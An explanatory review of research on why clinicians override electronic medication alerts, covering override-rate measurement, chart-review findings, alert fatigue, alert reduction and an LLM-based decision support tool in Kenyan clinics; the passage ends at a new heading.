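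Most researchers calculate the override rate per alert rather than per patient. This tends to raise the rate, because an alert that a doctor accepts usually doesn't come back, while one that a doctor overrides can return with the next order. Suppose ten patients each set off an allergy alert. For nine of them, the doctor changes the drug and the alert never returns. The tenth has a mistaken opioid allergy on file, like the patient with itching in the first section, and doctors override the alert on 20 successive orders. They have overridden 20 of 29 alerts, or 69%, but for only one patient in ten.

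In Leuven, the software multiplied alerts by using a badly chosen time window. It checked for interacting drugs from seven days before a new order to seven days after it, even if the patient would never take both at once. Patients often switch from an injected blood thinner to a tablet, and each switch could set off a very severe alert about taking two blood thinners together. These pairs produced 49.8% of all very severe alerts, and doctors overrode 92.2% of them, mostly noting that the two treatments did not overlap.

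Correcting the window could remove up to half the alerts without changing the override rate much. If all these blood-thinner alerts had disappeared, doctors would have overridden about 84% of the rest, compared with 88% before. A hospital that judged the correction by its override rate would conclude that little had improved.

### When a later change counts

Logs usually record what the prescriber did when the alert appeared. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) also checked what happened next in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, where alerts are passive lines of text beside the order. An earlier study by the same team had counted an override whenever the order went through unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. This time they also read the patients' records and found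 that many doctors had dropped the order when the alert appeared, then entered the identical prescription again. They counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

The log showed 200 of the sample's 382 alerts as overridden. Under the new definition, 355 were overridden, or 92.9%, so doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts they seemed to have heeded. Comparing 92.9% with 61.9% is less reliable than comparing the two counts within the sample, because the researchers chose 20 drug orders whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its rule database between the studies. But if doctors at other hospitals also re-enter orders, the override counts in those hospitals' logs are too low.

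Override counts from logs can also be too high. Some Leuven doctors stopped the other drug because of an interaction alert and then overrode the alert, so the log shows an override even though the alert had its intended effect. Of the 173 doctors who answered a survey there, 35.3% said their main reason for overriding was that the interaction was no longer present, and almost half said an alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Only about one doctor in ten replied, so those who did may have been the ones most interested in alerts.

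An alert's override rate depends on whether deferrals count as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* concerns an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 firings and asked for a reminder at the next visit in another 14.6%. Counting those reminder requests as overrides would raise the rate to 74%. The most common override reason was that the clinician would measure the blood pressure again, which many doctors would consider right before changing treatment.

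### How long clinicians keep an alert open

Timing how long alerts stay open is another way to find out whether clinicians read them. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1.2 million interruptive alerts over 17 months at the three hospitals and the outpatient clinics of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. It reports dwell time, the interval between an alert's appearance and the click that closed it. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient ones in under three seconds, and about a quarter of inpatient alerts in under two. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a person can read about a dozen words in three seconds.

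Hardly any of this time adds up to a burden on the typical clinician, who saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them. A small group had a very different experience. The 5% of clinicians with the most alerts saw 41% of the total, an average of 169 a month, which took them about 13 minutes. (The health system for which Khan and Schnipper cited 71 hours a month is almost certainly Duke, since the alert counts match, but Duke's own figure for inpatient alerts is about 59 hours.)

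The Duke researchers suspect that clinicians close many alerts by reflex, but they accept that clinicians may just be recognising a familiar message and deciding quickly. The results for a new alert, which asked clinicians to explain a patient's uncontrolled blood pressure, fit either account. The median time they spent on it fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third, and stayed there.

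Clinicians kept patient safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for other alerts. They may give important messages more thought, but safety alerts were also rarer and more often required typing or a change to the order. Inpatient alerts stayed open for a little over two seconds when a single click closed them, and about seven seconds when they required a menu choice or typed text. Clinicians presumably spent a few of the extra seconds finding the menu item.

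The Duke study leaves out interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because the software couldn't time them accurately. So its dwell times cannot explain the 90% figure, which comes mostly from interaction alerts.

### Three doctors and a thousand alerts

A high override rate or a short dwell time is evidence of mistakes only if we know how many of the alerts deserved attention. Suppose a hospital's software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are relevant to the patient. A careful doctor reads them all, acts on the 50 and correctly overrides the other 950, so her override rate is 95%.

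A second doctor overrides 900 of the alerts at random, 855 of them irrelevant and 45 relevant. His override rate is 90%, lower than the careful doctor's, but he has missed nearly all the relevant alerts. A third doctor overrides all 1,000. For both of these doctors, 95% of the overrides are right, because 95% of the alerts were irrelevant.

The override rate therefore cannot separate the attentive doctor from the other two. The share of overrides that are right can do so only when compared with the share of alerts that were irrelevant. Telling the doctors apart requires knowing how many of the 50 relevant alerts each one overrode. Alert fatigue would appear as an increase in that number.

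The Seoul records come close to providing that number. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge both the alert and the doctor's response in each of the 382 cases. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors responded appropriately in 353 cases (92.4%), usually by overriding a warning that didn't apply. But they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. In eight other cases, the doctor wrongly followed an irrelevant alert.

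Doctors in that department overrode 96% of irrelevant alerts and 54% of relevant ones, so they were not clicking at random. But they still missed more than half of the relevant alerts, which is not visible in the 92.4% figure. Their first reaction, which is the one in the log, did not indicate whether an alert was relevant. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those logged as not overridden.

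Those figures depend on a small number of relevant alerts and on somewhat unreliable judgements. Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Park and colleagues report 0.47 for the relevance of the alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as here, so the reviewers may have agreed more than these values suggest. The sample also left out interaction alerts and overrepresented alerts that doctors often overrode. The proportion of relevant alerts across the whole department was probably higher than 7.3%.

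### What chart reviewers conclude

Most reviewers have looked only at the alerts that doctors overrode. The systematic review gives a range of 29.4% to 100% for the share of overrides judged appropriate. The 100% refers to outpatients in a study of allergy alerts. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which examined warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys or build up when the kidneys fail. The review's table also includes lower values of 12% for both interaction and kidney alerts in one outpatient study, and 0% for a small set of interaction overrides in intensive care.

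In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, about 60% of all overrides at one hospital were appropriate, but the share varied widely by alert type. It was 98.0% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 62.0% for interaction alerts. It was 26.4% for age-based suggestions and 2.2% for suggestions about kidney function, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Duplicate and allergy alerts may score high because a doctor can often see at once that they are wrong. Changing a patient from one strength of a tablet to another sets off a duplicate alert, although nobody intends the patient to take both. Some alerts fire because of software faults, and overriding these is plainly right. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency department alert that appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the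 patient's record, and another that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part.

Interaction alerts are harder to judge. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers considered 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The researchers drew eight overrides at random from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the sample was not typical of the practices. Prescribers who override nearly every alert probably override more relevant ones than their colleagues do. If so, the share of appropriate overrides across all 1,718 prescribers would be higher than 68.2%, but this can't be checked from the study.

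The reviewers judged overrides inappropriate mostly from the names of the drugs. A physician and a pharmacist sorted the drug pairs by how strong the evidence was and how bad the reaction could be, and they marked an override inappropriate if the pair raised the risk of certain named harms. One of those harms was a sharp fall in blood pressure, which sildenafil (Viagra) can cause when taken with the prostate drug tamsulosin. It accounted for 45 of the 158 inappropriate overrides. The reviewers would have marked these overrides inappropriate even if the doctor had warned the patient and started with a low dose. Only overrides that passed this screen received a detailed chart review.

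In that second stage, the reviewers checked whether the prescriber had done what the override implied, such as ordering a blood test or adjusting a dose. The prescriber had done so in 214 of the 338 cases, or 43% of all 496 overrides. The share of right overrides is therefore either 68% or 43%, depending on whether an override still counts as right when the implied follow-up doesn't happen.

A second study from the Boston group, also led by Nanji, shows the role of the criteria more clearly. It covers outpatients in the same three years and reports the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts, so it appears to draw on the same body of alerts. Its reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, against 68.2% in the other study. Differences between the doctors can hardly explain so wide a gap, even though one sample was drawn from the heaviest overriders, so the criteria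 must account for much of it. In most of the studies in the systematic review, pairs of reviewers agreed closely, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, but that only shows that they applied their team's criteria consistently.

The Leuven hospital's own pharmacists checked overrides as part of their daily work. They read the typed justification for 14,320 overrides and looked into the patient's treatment. They saw no need to act on 96.8%. In the other 453 cases they sent the doctor a recommendation, and doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations.

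The Boston reviewers might not have approved 96.8% of the overrides, because a pharmacist deciding whether to contact a doctor needs a stronger reason to object than an academic applying a checklist. The Leuven system also silenced a patient's alert for 14 days after each review. Even so, the pharmacists' decisions show where the useful warnings were. Among 8,159 overridden blood-thinner alerts, they found only 88 in which the patient was actually taking two blood thinners at once, and doctors accepted their advice in all 88. For alerts about taking cholesterol-lowering statins with certain antibiotics, a combination that can damage muscle, the pharmacists intervened in 12.6% of cases. Doctors had overridden these alerts at about the same rate as the rest, 86.6%.

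### Harm after an override

Several studies also examined what happened to the patients. Most of this work comes from intensive care units, where patients receive many dangerous drugs and staff monitor them closely enough to notice a reaction. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes Wong and colleagues' study of more than 47,000 overrides. The great majority were appropriate. The researchers identified seven injuries caused by drugs, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

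Wong and colleagues then ran a larger, prospective study in six intensive care units in Boston between July 2016 and April 2017. The hospital had by then moved to a commercial EHR that produced about five times as many alerts. Staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides against preset criteria and judged 81.6% appropriate. When a patient had gone on to receive the drug, other reviewers, who didn't know the pharmacists' judgments, searched the patient's chart for any injury it might have caused. The systematic review gives the results for each type of alert.

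| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Injuries per 100 appropriate overrides | Injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Geriatric | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |

Staff overrode kidney alerts more often than any other type, and those overrides were the most likely to be right. Many of the alerts concerned potassium or magnesium infusions, which are routine in intensive care, or patients whose kidneys were already recovering. Staff almost always accepted the geriatric alerts, and the few overrides were mostly wrong. In these units, the override rate did not reliably indicate the number of mistakes.

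Wong and colleagues report 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These are unweighted averages across five alert types, so a handful of geriatric overrides count as much as the roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0, almost the same ratio. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, the researchers estimated that the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

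Part of that sixfold difference probably comes from how the study defined its terms. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on the heart trace. An overly long interval can precede a dangerous heart rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's pre-treatment QT interval when judging whether an override was appropriate, and the other reviewers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds afterwards as an injury. If a patient's interval is already long, the override is more likely to be judged inappropriate and a later reading is more likely to pass 500 milliseconds, even if the new drug contributes little.

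The causes of the injuries were also mostly uncertain. The reviewers found 56 injuries and classed 52 as possibly due to the drug, since illness could equally have caused them. Of the 56, 36 were long QT readings. One patient died after a cardiac arrest that may have been related to an override, but that patient's QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on arrival. Patients with an inappropriate override also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer (0.52 to 3.98), but the override may not have prolonged the stay, since a long stay gives staff more time to make a mistake.

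A separate study by Wong and colleagues looked at alerts for doses above the recommended maximum, most often of insulin. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* reports that reviewers considered almost 90% of the overrides appropriate. Injuries followed 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones. The ratio is smaller than in the broader study, but harm was still more common after inappropriate overrides, as it was in the three other studies in the systematic review that compared harm. Overrides that reviewers consider inappropriate seem to carry more risk, though how much more is uncertain.

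These studies compare overrides only with other overrides. None of them includes patients whose doctors accepted the alert, or patients at a hospital without alerts, so they cannot establish how much harm the alerts prevent. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, searched the literature from 1990 to the end of 2024 for randomised trials and prospective studies that compared care with and without interaction-checking software, and found eight.

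## Do fewer or better-aimed alerts get more attention?

Since most alerts don't apply to the patient, a hospital could show fewer of them in the hope that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has provided evidence on the effects of both adding and removing alerts, because it first multiplied its interaction alerts and then halved them.

### A new record system in Boston

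On 31 May 2015 the hospital replaced its own outpatient record software with a commercial system from Epic. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the last six months of the old system with the first six months of the new one. It covered 3,277 clinicians who received interaction alerts in the outpatient clinics. The study counted an alert as accepted if the clinician cancelled the new order or stopped the drug it interacted with.

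The number of prescriptions stayed about the same in the new system, but interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and medication alerts of all types rose from about 9 to 36. Clinicians accepted 30.7% of the interruptive interaction alerts in the old system and 6.2% in the new one. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the middle tier.

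The 100% does not measure attention, because the most severe alerts in the old software were hard stops that made the prescriber drop one of the two drugs before going on. The new system allowed no hard stops for interactions, so the fall to 8.4% mostly reflects what clinicians did once they could go ahead. The middle tier gives a fairer comparison, because clinicians could override those alerts in both systems.

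The two systems also used different lists of interactions. Hospital staff had spent two decades refining the old list, while the new one came almost unaltered from a commercial supplier, First Databank. If the extra alerts mattered less, clinicians could have been right to override more of them. To check this, Wright and colleagues compared drug pairs that were on both lists.

| Drug pair | Tier | Accepted, old system | Accepted, new system |
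|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | most severe | 56 of 56 | 8 of 37 |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | most severe | 44 of 44 | 11 of 61 |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | middle | 212 of 716 | 158 of 1,773 |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | middle | 125 of 608 | 139 of 2,391 |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | middle | 133 of 419 | 61 of 341 |

Acceptance also fell for the same pairs, so the longer list can't fully explain the drop. But the rates exaggerate how much prescribing changed. The six most common middle-tier pairs set off 2,541 alerts in the old system and 5,685 in the new one for about the same number of orders, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The acceptance rate for these pairs fell by more than two-thirds, from 27% to 8%, while the number of accepted alerts fell by about a third, from 682 to 463. Repeats of the same warning for the same patient, which inflate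 override rates, may account for part of the gap.

The evidence is clearer for the most severe drug pairs. Five of them were on both lists, and an expert panel had classed these as combinations nobody should ever prescribe. Clinicians dropped a drug after all 172 alerts for these pairs in the old system, which required it, and after 28 of 173 in the new one, which didn't.

### Switching off the lesser alerts

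The alert committee suspected that the least severe alerts were tiring clinicians. From 1 March 2016 the software showed those alerts only to users who ticked a box. The number of interaction alerts fell by 50.5%. Clinicians accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts in the six months after the change, up from 9.1% in the six months before. Acceptance of the middle tier rose from 6.9% to 9.2% over the same period.

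Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is real but that other changes outweighed it. If volume alone had caused the collapse, halving the volume should have undone much more of it. However, the small recovery can't establish how much of the original fall was due to fatigue. Clinicians still received dose, duplicate and allergy alerts, so medication alerts as a whole fell by only a fifth, from about 35 per 100 orders to 28, which was still three times as many as in the old system. Wright and colleagues also suggest that clinicians who have stopped trusting a system may not trust it again when it shows fewer alerts.

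They mostly blame how the new system presented its alerts. The old one blocked the order, asked for a reason or only displayed a note, depending on severity. The new one interrupted clinicians for all three tiers, distinguished them only by colour, icon and label, and made the reason optional. It also showed the alerts when clinicians signed the orders instead of when they picked the drug, and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also described quickly dismissing alerts that came at the wrong moment.

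The main evidence that losing the tiers was to blame is an earlier study, *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). Wright and colleagues describe it as a before-and-after comparison in their own outpatient software, in which adding tiers raised acceptance from 34% to 100% for the most severe alerts and from 10% to 29% for the middle ones. But Paterno and colleagues studied inpatients, and *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes the study as a comparison of two hospitals, one with tiers and one without. If so, other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. The 100% again came from a hard stop, so only the middle-tier figures are evidence about attention.

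Another hospital, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, had a similar result after it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, where the researchers could tell which alert the clinician was responding to, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of other kinds of alerts didn't rise. It stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

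Even the rise to 3.9% may not reflect a change in attention. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 single interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 after it. If they had always accepted about 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would produce these figures with no change in behavior. The researchers acknowledge that comparing severe alerts alone might have shown no change, but their records didn't separate the two kinds before January 2014. The Boston study avoids this problem by comparing each tier with itself.

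### Overload or habituation

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for two processes. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that the useful ones are hard to pick out. A hospital would treat this by removing alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital would treat this by retiring old alerts or making them look new.

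In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for signs of each in the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The data covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug interaction and allergy alerts. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

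Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician handled. It also did not decline steadily after a new reminder appeared. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data had an early peak followed by a drop, and that was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

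The data therefore support overload from numerous and repeated alerts, but not desensitisation or general busyness. The finding about repeats needs some caution because ignored reminders tend to come back, so clinicians who ignore more of them probably see more repeats. Consistent with this, clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats after a first override, which suggests that repeating an overridden drug alert has almost no effect.

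The results for drug alerts are weaker evidence than those for reminders because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. The case against desensitisation also rests on only six reminders, shown to clinicians who already received thousands a year. Ancker and colleagues cite one study with the opposite result, in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

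### Finding the alerts that should not fire

If the number and repetition of alerts reduce clinicians' attention to them, a hospital could start with the alerts that interrupt most often. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how Mayo Clinic staff did this for the first half of 2023. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, not counting interaction and allergy alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had been firing at a steady rate, and users overrode them about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the remaining alerts.

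A panel of over 30 specialists reviewed those eight. They traced four to regulatory requirements, such as a nutrition screen at admission, which a hospital can't simply drop. The other three alerts had risen sharply during the period. One of them, which warned staff that a patient wasn't under the right infection precautions, surged in April 2023. Technicians found no fault in its logic and no recent change to the software. The alert had become a nuisance because Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time.

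A hospital could reduce unnecessary allergy alerts by checking whether the patient has already taken the drug. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, but they have not tested this.

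The lower figure is safer because a dose the patient took before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that staff gave the drug, not that the patient tolerated it. Suppressing alerts for all patients who had received the drug before would also remove 718 of the 1,074 alerts that clinicians accepted. Clinicians overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no earlier dose, so a filter would save them time, but they might still override most of the remaining alerts.

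Machine learning could in principle do this filtering by learning which alerts each prescriber tends to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among proposed remedies shown to be feasible only in single-site studies. But such a model would also learn prescribers' mistakes. In the Seoul emergency department from the last section, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts that were relevant to the patient, and a model trained on their clicks would tend to hide such alerts too.

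Some systems that show few alerts have high acceptance rates. *OntoPharma*, a study of a hospital prescribing system of that name, reports that clinicians accepted 48.7% of 823 alerts for 1,046 patients. They accepted 45.2% of the interaction alerts, far more than in Boston or Baltimore. The study had no comparison group that received more alerts, so the acceptance rate can't be attributed to low volume alone. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians in several departments accepted 31% of alerts based on cancer patients' genes, but there were only 26 alerts.

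### An AI system that interrupts for serious concerns

Fixed rules can trigger alerts based only on data in the fields they check. A large language model can also process the clinician's typed notes, so it might better identify when a warning applies. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build AI Consult, which checks both. AI Consult's users are mostly clinical officers, who have three years' training and a year's internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design and first large test. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

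AI Consult runs in the background whenever the clinician moves out of a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a soft stop. It opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

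Penda's staff set the threshold for red by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples. In early tests the system returned red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so they made it more lenient. They also tried running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward reversing it. This fits Wright and colleagues' suggestion that clinicians override late alerts more often.

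Penda measured ignored warnings by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was still red. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without access, because the model also ran on their visits without showing them its responses. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. Penda's reviewers considered the red alerts generally good, so Penda coached clinicians individually, appointed a champion at each clinic and told each clinician how their rate ranked against their colleagues'. Korom and colleagues report that the rate then fell substantially.

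The rate of visits left in red is a flawed measure, as Korom and colleagues partly acknowledge. A visit left in red may mean that the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or rightly disagreed with it. The same model that raises the alert also determines whether the problem has gone away, so a clinician may be able to turn red to yellow just by rewording the note. Ranking clinicians on the rate encourages them to clear red alerts even when the alerts are wrong. The system also gave red alerts more often than its design suggests, in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors before being alerted.

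Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes from almost 40,000 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. The reviewers judged only the notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details will improve the notes even when it doesn't improve the care. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

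*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same clinics that examined patients' outcomes more closely. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial ruled out a large benefit but not a small one. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans again scored better with the tool, while rates of correct antibiotic use did not differ.

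An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the decisions unjustified, so in most of the unjustified decisions clinicians had followed at least some of the advice.

Penda's clinicians seem to have paid more attention to these alerts than Boston's did to interaction warnings, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Adding a missing vital sign to a note takes less effort than replacing a drug, and Penda's figure is more generous because its panel counted partial compliance, while Boston's log counted cancelled orders. The trial also ran without the incentives Penda had used to lower its "left in red" rate. Clinicians still did not always comply fully, even though the advice was sound nine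 times out of ten.

### Whether heeded alerts help patients

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) measured whether kidney alerts at Yale led doctors to change treatment and whether patients did better. The trial included 5,060 hospital patients whose kidney function had suddenly worsened while they were taking a drug that might make it worse. The drugs were anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood pressure drugs, and stomach acid drugs called proton-pump inhibitors. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, a pop-up suggested stopping the drug.

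Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the other group. Within 14 days, 23.1% of patients in the alert group and 25.3% in the other group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, a difference within the range of chance (relative risk 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). The alerts didn't lose their effect over time or as doctors saw more of them, which agrees with the finding by Ancker and colleagues on desensitisation.

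One reason for the weak result is that most doctors didn't need the alert. They stopped the painkillers for 79% of patients without it and 82% with it. Across all three drug groups, the alert led doctors to stop a drug for about 130 extra patients. About a quarter of them, or 33, would have been expected to have a bad outcome, so stopping the drug could have prevented at most 33 bad outcomes. The alert group had 54 fewer, so some of that difference must have come from chance or from other changes in care that the alert prompted.

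The same problem affects the one group that seemed to benefit, patients on proton-pump inhibitors. Among them, 27% of those with the alert did badly, compared with 31% of those without it. Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that difference, and they acknowledge that the result may be due to chance.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear during prescribing, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. We would expect such a gap if some of the gains in uncontrolled studies came from changes other than the alerts. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal effects, and only two of the 13 trials clearly concealed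 which group the next participant would join.

Few of the studies measured patient outcomes. Bell and colleagues count ten that did in their summary and 11 in their results. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Another found more surgical infections after the change, though its researchers considered the number acceptable. Two of the seven were randomised trials. One found a lower risk of injury, and the other found that interaction alerts in intensive care reduced the prescribing of high-risk combinations and shortened patients' stays.

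## What do clinicians enter when a reason is required?

Clinicians who override an alert often have a good reason, and the software often asks for it. A pharmacist could use the answers to learn why a risky prescription is going ahead, and a hospital could use them to learn which of its rules are wrong. Many answers are too vague for either purpose, and some are meaningless.

### Four million overrides in Riyadh

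Alsaidan and colleagues examined all the medication alerts at the two hospitals of a university medical centre in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Prescribers ordered 5,114,310 drugs, the software showed 4,446,730 alerts, and prescribers overrode 95.2% of them. Every alert was a soft stop, which prescribers could override only by choosing a reason from a menu. They could then type a reason in a box.

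Clinicians had to enter a reason about 4,500 times a day in total. Four in five alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor could set off several by ordering tablets of different strengths to make up a single 9-milligram dose of warfarin. Each drug ordered for an inpatient produced more than three alerts on average.

| What the prescriber entered | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
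| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Six other menu options | 102,244 | 2.4% |
| Typed text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The menu included the option "No overridden reason selected", so a prescriber could meet the requirement without giving a reason. The most popular option was hardly more informative, since a doctor who overrides an alert has by definition approved the override. Most of the others recorded only that a physician or pharmacist had reviewed something or used their judgement, and none gave any information about the patient. A doctor who knew that the patient had taken both drugs safely for years had to type this in to record it.

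Some of the reasons prescribers chose can't have been true. They chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those reasons were given for other kinds of alerts.

The typed entries were worse. About 68% were meaningless, such as a single letter, a repeated letter, or "Gjgfh". Many of the rest repeated the menu, like "allowed by doctor". A few explained what had happened. In one case, the doctor had issued all of a patient's repeat prescriptions at once because they kept falling due on different days. Prescribers typed something intelligible for only about one override in a thousand, whichever figures are used (the two subtotals for typed text add up to slightly more than the total).

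Few of the overrides seem to have been wrong, however. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of them against patients' records and judged 244 (79.5%) appropriate. The researchers sampled most types of alert in roughly equal numbers, so that percentage doesn't apply to the hospitals as a whole. Duplicate warnings made up 79% of all overrides but only 37 of the 307 in the sample. The pharmacists judged 32 of those 37 appropriate, compared with 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides gives about 87%, but that estimate rests mainly on the 37 duplicate warnings. Most of the prescribers probably had a sound reason, but the pharmacists had to look for it in the patient's record.

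Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" option and tailoring the rest of the menu to each type of alert. Removing only the "no reason" option would give every override a recorded reason, but many prescribers would presumably switch to "physician approved override".

### How the menu shapes the answers

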